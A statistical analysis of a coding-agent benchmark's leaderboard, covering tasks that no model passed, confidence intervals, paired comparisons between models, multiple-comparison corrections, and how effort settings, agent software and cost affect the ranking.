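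Opus 5.5 also had lower completion rates on the conversions in its newer runs. On 6 October it averaged 95% on Habo and 99% on BlueWallet, and passed BlueWallet three times. On 26 October its averages were 49% and 79%, with two passes, even though its overall pass rate had risen. Opus 5.5's passes have made Google's methodology page out of date, since it still describes app conversions as unsolved.

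The conversions explain why Argon led in completion rate, but not why the models' results differ so much between the two measures. On the other 28 tasks, Sonnet's lead was about five points in completion rate and 20 points in pass rate. All the strong models can do the bulk of the work, which accounts for most of the completion rate, while the pass rate depends on the small part that remains.

Google found the same pattern when it replayed the agents' steps. Models typically got about 80% of a task done early and then made little progress. In one attempt at Habo, GPT-5.6 Sol was 84% complete after 94 steps. It finished at 86% after another 121 steps, without adding the statistics screen or dark theme support.

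A developer who plans to finish the job by hand may care more about completion than about passes. But a run that is 95% complete doesn't necessarily leave 5% of the work, because the weights in the grade don't measure how long repairs take. Restoring Bitwarden's missing animations might be quick, while finding one missing connection in an app that crashes could take much longer.

### The tasks no model passed

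Sixteen of the 30 tasks had no passes in Google's first table for version 2.0, on 17 September. The number fell to 11 on 26 October and to eight on 11 November. By then, 17 models had made 84 runs at each of the eight. Six older models that Google has since removed from the board never passed any of them either.

| Task | Sonnet 5.5 completion (%) | Argon completion (%) | Best of the 17 models (%) |
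|---|---|---|---|
| Convert Habo from Flutter to native Android | 21 | 95 | 99 |
| Build Food Vibes' design system and reusable screen components | 42 | 79 | 79 |
| Build Food Vibes' restaurant list | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| Add a ViewModel layer to Fossify File Manager | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Move Bitwarden from Navigation 2 to Navigation 3 | 95 | 36 | 95 |
| Move Fossify File Manager's main tabs and settings to Compose | 68 | 73 | 74 |
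| Move Now in Android from Hilt to Koin | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Move WordPress's invitation screen to Compose | 71 | 58 | 92 |

A *ViewModel* holds the data for a screen separately from the code that draws it, so the data survives when the user rotates the phone. Ten of the 17 models averaged 94% or 95% on the ViewModel task, including Sonnet 5.5 in first place and Meta's Muse Wonder in twelfth. Models of such different strength are unlikely to score nearly the same by coincidence, so they are probably all failing the same check.

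That check might test a real requirement that every model misses, or it might be stricter than the instructions and reject apps that do everything the agent was asked to do.

The results give good evidence that models can share a real mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra both stopped at 88% on the video player, and the attempt Google describes had a fault that any user would notice. Other models passed that task, so the test was fair enough to pass. Google also names real faults in two of the eight tasks that no model passed. Animations were missing in Bitwarden, and a screen and the dark theme were missing in Habo.

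Repeated low scores on a task don't always mean that models can't pass it, as Signal's phone number screen shows. Seven of the 17 models, including Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, averaged exactly 11% on it, but Gemini 4 Carbon passed twice, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed once each. GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro both averaged 29%, which is what one perfect run and four runs at 11% or 12% would produce. Most runs therefore seem to have lost nearly all their marks at one obstacle, and a run that cleared it could go on to pass.

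The November results also suggest that a task with no passes may just need more attempts. Three tasks came off the unpassed list that month: Food Vibes' sign-in screens, its map, and Signal's chat colour screen. None of the models that passed them was better overall than the October leaders, and each passed only once.

The WordPress task looks like an ordinary hard problem. The models' average scores on it range from 15% to 92%, so they don't all stall at the same level, and the best score has risen from 71% since September.

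The two Fossify tasks are more suspicious. Their best scores were 95% and 74% in both September and November, although the leading models had improved a great deal on the rest of the test. Google uses the ViewModel task as an example of work that models do well. It reports that they applied the pattern consistently across 44 screens and more than 7,000 lines of code, and doesn't name a fault that would explain why every run failed.

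The task of moving Now in Android to Koin also raises doubts. Thirteen models passed the same kind of migration in Bitwarden, with 27 passes in 84 runs, but no model passed it in Now in Android. Four models averaged 93% there and three averaged 47%. Another three averaged 65%, which is what two runs at 93% and three at 47% would give. Runs seem to stop at either 47% or 93%, and neither is a pass. The cause could be a strict test or an easily missed connection in this app.

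On Habo, Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 99% without a single pass. If appearance counts for two-thirds of the grade, as in Google's published example of a Flutter conversion, an otherwise perfect run with a visual mark of 98.5% would be 99% complete and would fail, even though a developer might not be able to see what was wrong with the app.

Google's review process makes unfair tests less likely, but the reviewers still had to recognise when a solution that failed the tests actually worked, which is difficult in an app with dozens of screens.

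The published results don't show whether these eight tasks are very hard or partly unfair. The instructions and tests would help answer that, as would a human-written solution that passes, but Google's methodology page doesn't mention one. On the present evidence, difficulty better explains the WordPress and Bitwarden results, while the ViewModel task most needs checking for unfairness.

No model passed any of these eight tasks, so leaving them out would raise all the pass rates without changing the ranking. Sonnet 5.5 would go from 40.0% to 54.5%, and Argon from 21.3% to 29.1%. Correcting a faulty test could change the ranking, however, because the test might have rejected more working solutions from some models than from others.

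## How much of the order could be chance

Most of the order among the top six models in the October table could be luck. The confidence intervals run from 24.0 to 56.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 15.3 to 42.7 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 10.0 to 33.3 for Gemini 4 Argon. Although all three overlap, a task-by-task comparison gives fairly good evidence that Sonnet is better than Argon. That evidence is weaker if the nine tasks from the Food Vibes app count as fewer than nine separate tests.

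### What the intervals measure

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the method that most later work on this subject starts from. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. A model's score on the test is then an estimate of its true score, the one it would get on the whole pool, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far off the estimate might be. If the method works perfectly, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way contain the true score.

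Google's results for each task are enough to reproduce Sonnet's interval approximately.

1. Start with Sonnet's pass rate at each of the 30 tasks, which ranges from 100% at four of them to zero at fifteen. The average is 40%.
2. The *standard deviation* measures how widely the 30 task results spread around that average. Here it is about 0.43, or 43 percentage points, which is large because Sonnet either passed a task nearly every time or never passed it.
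3. Dividing by the square root of the number of tasks gives the *standard error*, the typical error in the average: 0.43 / √30 ≈ 0.079.
4. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives a range of about 25% to 55%.

Google's range of 24 to 56 is nearly the same. Google doesn't explain its calculation on the methodology page, but the ends of every interval match a whole number of passes (36 and 84 out of 150 for Sonnet), as they would if Google had used a *bootstrap*. This method involves drawing 30 tasks at random from the actual 30, allowing repeats, and averaging their scores, then repeating this thousands of times and discarding the most extreme 5% of the averages.

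The 150 runs include repeated attempts at the same tasks, so they provide less information than 150 independent results would. When Sonnet has already passed a task four times, a fifth pass adds little information about how it would do on other tasks. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers for this reason. Treating the runs as independent would give a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 150) = 0.04 and an interval from about 32% to 48%, which is only half as wide as it should be.

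### Luck in the runs and luck in the tasks

Two kinds of chance affect a score. A model can do better or worse on another attempt at the same task, and Google could have chosen 30 other tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first prediction noise and the second data noise.

Five runs per task are enough to estimate how much error comes from variation between runs and how much comes from the choice of tasks. For Sonnet, variation between runs contributes a standard error of about 2.3 points and the choice of tasks about 7.5, which combine to 7.8 because their squares add. Even a thousand runs of each of the same 30 tasks would therefore leave the interval almost as wide.

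For someone who cares only about these 30 tasks, just the first kind of luck matters. Sonnet's lead over Argon is then nearly six times its standard error, and its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol about three and a half times. Sonnet would almost certainly beat both again if the whole test were repeated. But its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is only 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so Opus could easily come first in a repeat with the same tasks.

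*evalci* (2026), a paper accompanying a software library for this kind of analysis, notes that one model's scores on two rounds of testing can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Sonnet's scores on two full sets of 150 runs would typically differ by two or three points, about the size of its lead over Opus.

But most developers will use the models on their own apps, which need different changes from these 30. The uncertainty about other tasks therefore matters to them, and Google is right to publish the wider intervals.

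Those intervals may be slightly too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions in which they knew each model's true ability. With 100 questions, standard intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Standard and bootstrap intervals both did badly with fewer questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which start from a range of possible abilities and update it with the results. Each simulated question had a single pass or fail, while an Android Bench task has an average of five, so the size of the shortfall may differ for Android Bench.

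Standard errors that are too small seem to be common. According to a summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical pipelines for evaluating language models understate them by 40 to 60%.

### Why overlapping intervals don't make two models equal

Sonnet's true score could be near the bottom of its interval, and Argon's could be near the top of its own, but both happening together is less likely than either one alone. For two models tested separately, the standard error of the gap is √(7.8² + 6.0²) ≈ 9.9 points, less than the 13.8 points from adding the two errors.

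Sonnet and Argon also did the same tasks. Much of the uncertainty in each score comes from how hard the 30 tasks happened to be, and a harder set would probably have lowered both scores. A *paired comparison* takes the difference between the two models' scores on each task, so the shared difficulty cancels out. Miller recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions.

Google doesn't publish paired comparisons. The ones here are new calculations from Google's October results for each task, not Google's own figures.

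| Sonnet's passes minus Argon's | Number of tasks | Total difference |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 1 | +5 |
| +4 | 2 | +8 |
| +3 | 4 | +12 |
| +2 | 1 | +2 |
| +1 | 4 | +4 |
| 0 | 16 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | 30 | +28 |

Sonnet did better on 12 tasks, Argon on 2, and they tied on 16. In 14 of the ties, neither model passed a single run. Those 14 tasks widen each model's own interval but don't favour either model.

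The 28 extra passes in 150 runs amount to a mean gap of 18.7 points. The differences across the 30 tasks have a standard deviation of 33.2 points, so the standard error of the mean gap is 33.2 / √30 ≈ 6.1 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the *t* statistic, 18.7 / 6.1 ≈ 3.1.

With 30 independent tasks, two equally good models would produce a *t* beyond about 2.05 in either direction only 5% of the time, and one as large as 3.1 about 0.5% of the time. Without the pairing, *t* would have been only 1.9. The 95% interval for Sonnet's lead runs from about 6 to 31 points, so Sonnet is probably better than Argon at this kind of work, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

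The same calculation for other pairs gives a mixed picture.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 over Opus 5.5 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 over GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.7 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 over GPT-6 Astra | 12.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 over Fable 5.1 | 17.3 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 over Argon | 18.7 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Opus 5.5 over Argon | 16.0 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
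| GPT-6.1 Sol over Argon | 8.0 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra over Argon | 6.7 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Fable 5.1 over Argon | 1.3 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Argon over Qwen3.8 Max | 8.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Sonnet's lead over Opus could easily be due to chance, and so could the leads of GPT-6.1 Sol, Astra and Fable 5.1 over Argon. It is therefore much less certain that Argon belongs in sixth place than that it is well behind the top model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 29.3% and Argon 21.3%, but two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five.

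A smaller gap can be stronger evidence if it is more consistent. Sonnet's lead over Fable 5.1 is smaller than its lead over Argon but more consistent, so it has a higher *t*. Argon's 8.8-point lead over Qwen3.8 Max is also more consistent, and therefore more convincing, than GPT-6.1 Sol's 8.0-point lead over Argon. Argon's lead over Qwen is the only one of the ten gaps between neighbours in the October table with a *t* above 2.05.

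These differences in consistency also explain why a single interval beside each model isn't enough to compare every pair of models, a problem Wang describes for leaderboards in general. GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra tend to pass the same tasks, and the standard error of the gap between them is 3.8 points. The standard error of the gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra is 7.4 points, although all three models have intervals of similar width.

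### Nine tasks from one app

The calculations so far have assumed that the 30 tasks are independent, but they aren't, because they come from only eleven apps. Nine tasks belong to Food Vibes, five each to Signal and Now in Android, three to Bitwarden and two to Fossify File Manager, while the other six apps have one each. A model that is good at turning the Food Vibes designs into screens will probably do better on several of that app's tasks.

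How much this matters depends on how similar the tasks are. Qiu (2026) measured the effect on two benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. For school maths problems made by changing details in templates, scores from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. The effect was much smaller for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to Python software, where 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

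Android Bench is probably closer to the second case, since building a map and building a filters screen are different jobs even in the same app. But it has too few tasks to measure the effect well.

The simplest check is to remove Food Vibes and rank the models on the other 21 tasks. Another is to give each of the eleven apps equal weight, however many tasks it has. Huang (2026) uses the second approach on SWE-bench in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* and points out that it measures something different from the raw score.

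| Model | All 30 tasks (%) | Without Food Vibes (%) | Each app weighted equally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40.0 | 36.2 | 32.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 29.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.3 | 34.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.0 | 29.5 | 33.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.7 | 25.7 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 21.3 | 22.9 | 23.4 |

Without Food Vibes, Opus comes first by one pass in 105 runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol is two passes behind Sonnet. If each app has equal weight, the two OpenAI models tie for first. This equal-weight ranking is unstable because the book search app has only one task but counts as much as all of Food Vibes. Astra passed that task five times and Sonnet once. Still, Sonnet's first place depends on the mix of apps, since removing just the three Bitwarden tasks would leave it tied with Opus at 37.8%.

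Argon stays near the bottom of the six in every column, so the choice of apps doesn't explain its low ranking. Sonnet's lead over it is less certain. Without Food Vibes, the lead falls from 18.7 to 13.3 points and *t* falls from 3.1 to about 1.9, just short of the usual cutoff of 2.09 for 21 tasks. *t* falls partly because the gap is smaller and partly because there are fewer tasks.

Dropping the Food Vibes tasks is a harsh test, because they are real Android work and are the ones no model could have seen in training. A fairer approach would keep them but account for how they are related.

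Miller gives a formula that adjusts the standard error for related questions. With the eleven apps as groups, it produces a standard error of 5.2 points for Sonnet's lead over Argon, compared with 6.1 points without the adjustment. The lower figure would make the evidence look stronger, but such corrections are unreliable with few groups. In Qiu's SWE-bench experiment, intervals made by resampling whole projects should have contained the true score 95% of the time, but did so only 53% of the time when the sample had two projects.

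*FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents set up software environments, uses a method that doesn't need an estimate of the standard error. Its tasks fall into 14 families. If two models are equally good, the gap between them in each family could just as easily have favored the other model. The method therefore reverses the sign of the gap in every possible combination of families and counts how often the resulting overall gap is at least as large as the real one.

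First, the method can treat each Android Bench task as its own family. Sonnet and Argon differed on 14 tasks, which gives 16,384 combinations of signs. Of these, 84 (0.5%) produce a gap as large as the real one. The *t* calculation agrees with this result, so the small number of tasks hasn't badly distorted it.

Grouping by app changes the result. Sonnet had 14 more passes than Argon on Food Vibes, 8 more on Signal, 3 more each on Now in Android and Bitwarden, and 1 more each on Droidcon and the book search app. Argon had 2 more on Pocket Casts, and they tied on the other four apps. If chance decided which model led on each of the seven apps with a difference, there would be 128 equally likely combinations, and 10 of them (7.8%) would give a gap at least as large as the real one, in favor of either model.

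By the usual 5% standard, this isn't enough to rule out chance. But with only seven apps, the method could not have given a figure below 1.6% even if Sonnet had led on all of them. The right figure for Sonnet and Argon is probably between 0.5% and 7.8%, depending on how much the tasks within an app have in common. The evidence still favours Sonnet, though less firmly than a *t* of 3.1 suggests.

### Picking out the winner

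A model usually ranks first through both ability and luck. The standard error on the gap between Sonnet and Opus is 6.0 points, so even if they were equally good at Android work, one would finish ahead by 4.8 points on average. Sonnet's actual lead is smaller, at 2.7 points.

The top score among eleven models is also more likely to be too high than too low, because a model is more likely to come first when luck has raised its score. On a fresh set of similar tasks, Sonnet would probably score somewhat less than 40%.

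Comparing many models can also produce false differences. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would be expected to produce two or three apparent differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and found a false difference in at least one of the six pairs in 19% of the simulations.

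The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The *Holm correction* is slightly less strict, applying the full Bonferroni standard to the strongest result and then relaxing it a little for each one after that. Mandujano Reyes tried both on six real models and 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards.

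The top six models on Android Bench also form 15 pairs. Three pairs have a *t* above 2.05: Sonnet over Fable 5.1, Sonnet over Argon, and Opus over Argon. After the Holm correction, only Sonnet's lead over Fable 5.1 remains significant.

The number of comparisons to allow for depends on the reader's question. Huang says an ordinary interval is enough for a claim about two models named in advance, but a claim about the winner has to allow for the other comparisons. Someone who decided before 26 October to compare Argon with GPT-6.1 Sol has made one comparison, and got an unclear answer. Someone who compares Argon with Sonnet because Sonnet came first has chosen the pair after seeing the results, so they have to allow for the other comparisons.

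If that reader allows for all ten of Argon's rivals, the Bonferroni standard is 0.5%. Sonnet's lead narrowly meets that standard under the *t* calculation (0.45%) but narrowly misses it under the sign-reversing one (0.51%). Mandujano Reyes had a similar borderline case, in which two reasonable methods disagreed about one pair.

With all 55 pairs, the standard is about 0.09%. Sonnet's leads over the five models from Qwen3.8 Max down all meet it, with *t* values from 4.0 to 4.6. None of the gaps among the top six meet it. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks 13 models by the performance of the code they write, applies the Holm correction to its 78 pairs and calls models that no other model significantly beats *tied leaders*. By that definition, Argon and the five models above it were tied leaders in October. The six may not be equal, since a test with 30 tasks can miss real differences.

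Leaderboards with more tasks have the same problem when the scores are close. Huang compared the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Five of the 45 pairs showed a stable difference when each pair was considered separately, with a minimum gap of two points. No pair did when the intervals were adjusted for all 45 comparisons.

### How many tasks it would take

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% standard, with no allowance for multiple comparisons, the formula comes to

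n ≈ 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences)² / (gap)².

With 30 tasks, Android Bench can reliably detect a gap of about 17 points or more in a comparison like Sonnet's with Argon. The observed gap was 18.7 points, so the benchmark is only just large enough to separate first place from sixth. If Sonnet's true lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is the observed 10.7 points, detecting it would take about 95 tasks. Detecting Sonnet's 2.7-point lead over Opus would take nearly 1,200. These estimates assume that new tasks would vary as much as the current ones and that each would come from a different app. Adding tasks only from Food Vibes would provide less information.

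Running the existing tasks more times would help much less than adding tasks. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions once, variation between runs is usually the larger source of error. This is also true of single runs by Sonnet and Argon, but Google has already averaged five runs. With unlimited runs, the standard error of Sonnet's lead would fall only from 6.1 to 5.1 points. A test with 100 independent tasks and five runs of each would reduce it to about 3.3 points.

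A ranking depends on how often each model completes the tasks, and a single pass shows only that a model can complete one. Some builders of small benchmarks might answer that very hard tasks make up for a small sample, because no model moves Signal's image-loading code into Kotlin by guessing, so even one pass is informative. Wang accepts this for a first success at something that had seemed impossible, but argues that ordinary statistical standards apply once several models can succeed.

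Wang suggests that smaller and harder tests should record more about each task than whether the model passed. Google's completion rate is an attempt at that, but it doesn't settle which model is ahead, because it ranks Argon above Sonnet.

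## What effort settings, agent software and cost do to the ranking

Google ran the models in the October table at different effort settings and with different agents. The top three ran at max effort, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon ran at high, and nearly every model used an agent from its own maker. These differences could easily move a model by a place or two, but they probably don't explain how far Argon finished behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Ranking the models by cost per solved task changes the order more. Sonnet 5.5 drops from first of the eleven models to last, and GPT-6.1 Sol is by far the cheapest of the top six.

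### What the effort labels mean

Models reason by writing text, much of which the user never sees. Their makers charge by the *token*, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. At higher effort a model usually writes more tokens, and an agent may read more files or test its work more often. OpenAI says higher effort doesn't change a model's price per token but can change how many tokens it uses, and so the total cost.

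Each company defines its own effort settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page lists six for that model: none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, with medium as the default. If Astra has the same six, it ran two steps below GPT-6.1 Sol. Forlini's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists only low, medium and high for that model. According to Samaa TV's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.8 with new effort controls*, the older Opus 4.8 used high by default and had xhigh above it. No Gemini model has a max label in the October or November table. High may be the top setting for Gemini 4, or Google may have chosen not to run it at a higher one.

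Models at the same effort setting can also take very different amounts of time. Argon took 52.8 hours at high, while Astra took 7.9 hours at high and GPT-6.1 Sol took 26.6 hours at max. Server speed affects these times, so they don't measure effort directly. Running at max doesn't guarantee a good result either, since Kimi K3 ran at max for 66.2 hours and came eighth.

Google added reasoning effort to the results on 26 October, according to its update log, but doesn't explain there or on the methodology page why the settings differ. All the Anthropic and OpenAI models added since that day ran at max, so Google may now use the highest setting available for each new model.

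If so, Google hasn't applied the rule to older entries. The results for Astra and Fable 5.1, including time and cost, are identical in the 17 September and 26 October tables, so Google only added the word "high" to the old runs. Opus 5.5 is an exception because it has new results at max effort.

### Opus 5.5 before and after

The two sets of results for Opus 5.5 are the nearest thing on the leaderboard to an experiment on effort.

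| | 6 October (no effort label) | 26 October (max) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 32.7% | 37.3% |
| Passes in 150 runs | 49 | 56 |
| Completion rate | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Hours per full benchmark run | 15.2 | 56.6 |
| Cost per full benchmark run | $215.4 | $1,150.3 |

Opus gained seven passes over five full benchmark runs, or 1.4 per run, but took 3.7 times as long and cost 5.3 times as much. Each run cost $935 more, so each additional pass cost about $670. In the earlier results, the average cost per pass was $22.

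Comparing the two sets of runs can't isolate the effect of the effort setting. Google hasn't said which setting the earlier runs used, though high is a reasonable guess if Opus 5.5 has the same default as Opus 4.8. Anthropic could also have updated Claude Code or changed its prices between the two sets.

Opus gained 19 passes across six tasks and lost 12 across six others, for a net gain of seven. On nine of these 12 tasks, the number of passes changed by two or more.

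| Task | Passes on 6 October | Passes on 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Food Vibes: filters screen | 0/5 | 5/5 |
| Signal: edit-profile screens to Compose | 0/5 | 5/5 |
| Now in Android: picture-in-picture | 1/5 | 5/5 |
| Food Vibes: user account | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Now in Android: Kotlin Multiplatform | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Droidcon: accessibility | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Now in Android: profile photo | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| Food Vibes: navigation bar and search screen | 3/5 | 1/5 |
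| Bitwarden: Hilt to Koin | 4/5 | 0/5 |

The two rises from 0/5 to 5/5 are probably real. When five of ten runs pass, all five passes would fall in the same group of five by chance less than 1% of the time. The drop on Bitwarden's move to Koin is less convincing, because a split like that would happen by chance about 5% of the time, and any of the 30 tasks could have produced one. Some of the losses could be real too, since a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to break something that already worked.

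The evidence for an overall gain is weak. The gain is 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 3 points from random variation between runs alone. Two sets of runs at the same setting would differ by at least 4.7 points about one time in eight.

### What max effort might do for Argon

If Argon gained as much as Opus did, its score would rise from 21.3% to about 26%. That would put it fifth in the October table, ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind Astra. But Fable and Astra also ran at high effort. If all three gained that much, Argon would be sixth and Astra would move above GPT-6.1 Sol into third place.

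This projection is based only on Opus, whose own gain is very uncertain. The 95% interval on these 30 tasks runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of about 11. An 11-point gain would put Argon in third place at 32%, still well below Sonnet's 40%. Argon might also respond to extra effort differently from Opus, if it has a higher setting.

Effort might also have contributed to Sonnet 5.5's rise. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, had 10 passes on 6 October and cost $283.7, with no effort label. Sonnet 5.5 had 60 passes at max effort and cost 5.6 times as much, close to the increase for Opus. The higher setting could therefore account for most of the extra cost, but it is much less likely to account for most of the 50 extra passes, since Opus gained only seven.

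### One agent for each model

On its methodology page, Google says that testing with several coding agents shows how the design of the agent affects results for developers. Measuring that effect requires running the same model with different agents, but the leaderboard doesn't list any model with more than one agent. Google's log for 17 September lists results for Gemini 3.6 Flash with two agents, the Antigravity SDK and pi, but the archived table for that day includes neither result.

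Testing each model with its maker's agent makes practical sense because a developer who pays for Claude is likely to use Claude Code, so the score for the pair is the one useful to them. That score is less useful for deciding which company has the better model, as the Gemini models' shared failure on Signal's move to Kotlin showed.

### What new software did in July

Google once changed the agent while keeping the tasks and many of the models the same. On 8 July 2026 it moved version 1.0 of the benchmark to Harbor and replaced the first version of *mini-swe-agent*, a simple general-purpose agent, with the second.

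In the first version, a model wrote its commands as text inside a marked block, and the agent searched the text for them. In the second, the model has to send each command through its maker's *tool-calling* interface, which is built for requesting actions. Models that followed the old instructions kept writing commands as text, which the new agent didn't run. Google rewrote the instructions to prevent this and added guidance about Android. The July results therefore combine the effects of a new agent, a new way of sending commands and new instructions.

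| Model | 9 June (%) | 8 July (%) | Cost in June ($) | Cost in July ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 42.0 | 62.5 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.6 | 67.6 | 42.5 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.4 | 67.0 | 40.4 | 127.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.7 | 71.1 | 147.1 | 165.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 80.2 | 134.2 | 138.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.4 | 73.7 | 47.9 | 87.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 124.3 | 96.5 |

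In its July announcement, Google described the result as a minor shift in scoring. That is fair for most of the models. Seventeen appear in both tables, and 16 of them have new results, with a median gain of about five points. None of the scores fell. (The seventeenth, Gemma 4 26B, has exactly the same score, time and cost in both months, so Google apparently didn't rerun it, although the announcement says it reran every model.)

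But the gains were uneven enough to change the order. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from five points behind Claude Opus 4.7 to more than two points ahead. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gained 20.5 points, more than the 18.7-point gap between Argon and Sonnet 5.5 in October. It may have gained so much because it often formatted its commands wrongly under the old system, which the new interface would have fixed.

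An agent built by the model's own maker is unlikely to have such a basic mismatch, so changing the agent probably wouldn't give Argon 20 points. A gain of five points, which was typical in July, would lift it past Fable 5.1. But the two versions of the benchmark are so different that the July figures are only a rough guide to how much agent software can affect scores on longer tasks.

Developers can test an agent's effect themselves on version 1.0, because Harbor lets them choose which agent to run on its tasks. But the best models already score so high on that version that a better agent could raise their scores only a little.

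### The cost of a solved task

The average cost per solved task, including the cost of failed attempts, is the cost of a full benchmark run divided by 30 times the pass rate. For Sonnet 5.5, that is $1,574.9 / (30 × 0.40), or about $131. Replacing the cost with hours gives the working time per solved task.

| Model | Pass rate (%) | Cost per solved task ($) | Hours per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
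| GPT-6 Luna | 10.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.3 | 11.3 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 7.3 | 11.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.0 | 14.4 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 21.3 | 41.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.0 | 44.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 12.5 | 68.9 | 12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.7 | 72.4 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.3 | 102.7 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.0 | 116.2 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40.0 | 131.2 | 5.9 |

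Based on its 6 October results, Opus 5.5 would have cost $22 and taken 1.6 hours per solved task. A developer paying for many tasks might well prefer that to the higher score at max effort.

Argon costs slightly less than Astra per solved task, but takes almost nine times as long. GPT-6.1 Sol had more passes than Argon, at a little over a third of the cost per full run and in half the time. None of the overall figures favours Argon over Sol, though Argon did better on a few individual tasks, such as the video player.

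GPT-6 Luna has by far the lowest cost per solved task, but it passed only 16 of its 150 runs, and a low cost doesn't help a developer whose task the model can't solve. Google also warns that a run's total cost can be low because the model gave up early, and advises comparing costs only between models with similar pass and completion rates. Sol and Astra are similar enough to compare. Sol costs about a quarter as much as Astra but takes more than three times as long.

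For work this large, the price of the model may not matter much, because even $131 is much less than a few days of a developer's work usually costs. One attempt by Sonnet costs about $49 more than one by Sol and is 10.7 percentage points more likely to pass, so each extra success costs about $460. Sonnet is the better buy if there will be only one attempt and a finished task saves more than $460 in wages.

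### Why Sonnet cost more than Opus

A full run by Sonnet 5.5 cost 37% more than one by Opus 5.5, although Sonnet is supposed to be the cheaper line. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* page lists that model at $2 per million input tokens (the text it reads) and $10 per million output tokens (the text it writes).

Sonnet's higher cost is probably due to its using many more tokens. At the same price per token and with the same mix of input and output, it would have used 37% more than Opus. Anthropic normally charges less per token for Sonnet, so the real difference was probably larger. Sonnet also took 25% longer.

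On 6 October, a run by the older Sonnet 5 cost $283.7, while one by Opus 5.5 cost $215.4. A weaker model with a lower price can cost more to run if it needs more attempts to get each part of the work right.

Much of the cost probably came from input tokens, because an agent normally resends the whole conversation to the model at each step, including the files it has opened. Sonnet 5.5 cost an average of $52 per task, which would buy more than five million output tokens at Sonnet 5's price. To produce that many in under two and a half hours, it would have had to generate about 600 a second, which is implausibly fast for a single stream of text.

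To reduce this expense, model makers offer a discount on text that the model has recently read, known as *cached input*. OpenAI charges $4 per million tokens for ordinary input to GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.40 for cached input. The model took 215 steps in the attempt at the Habo conversion that Google describes. If it reread 50,000 tokens at each step, the input would cost $43 at the full price and $4.30 at the cached price. An agent's use of the cache can therefore affect the cost as much as the choice of model does.

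### Is GPT-6.1 Sol really so cheap?

The case for GPT-6.1 Sol depends heavily on its surprisingly low cost of $99.5 per full run. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $235.8, while GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, cost $53.2. In the November table, GPT-6.1 Terra cost $178.3, nearly twice as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, although both ran at max effort and Terra finished sooner. GPT-6.1 Sol also took more than four times as long as its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, but cost only about $6 more.

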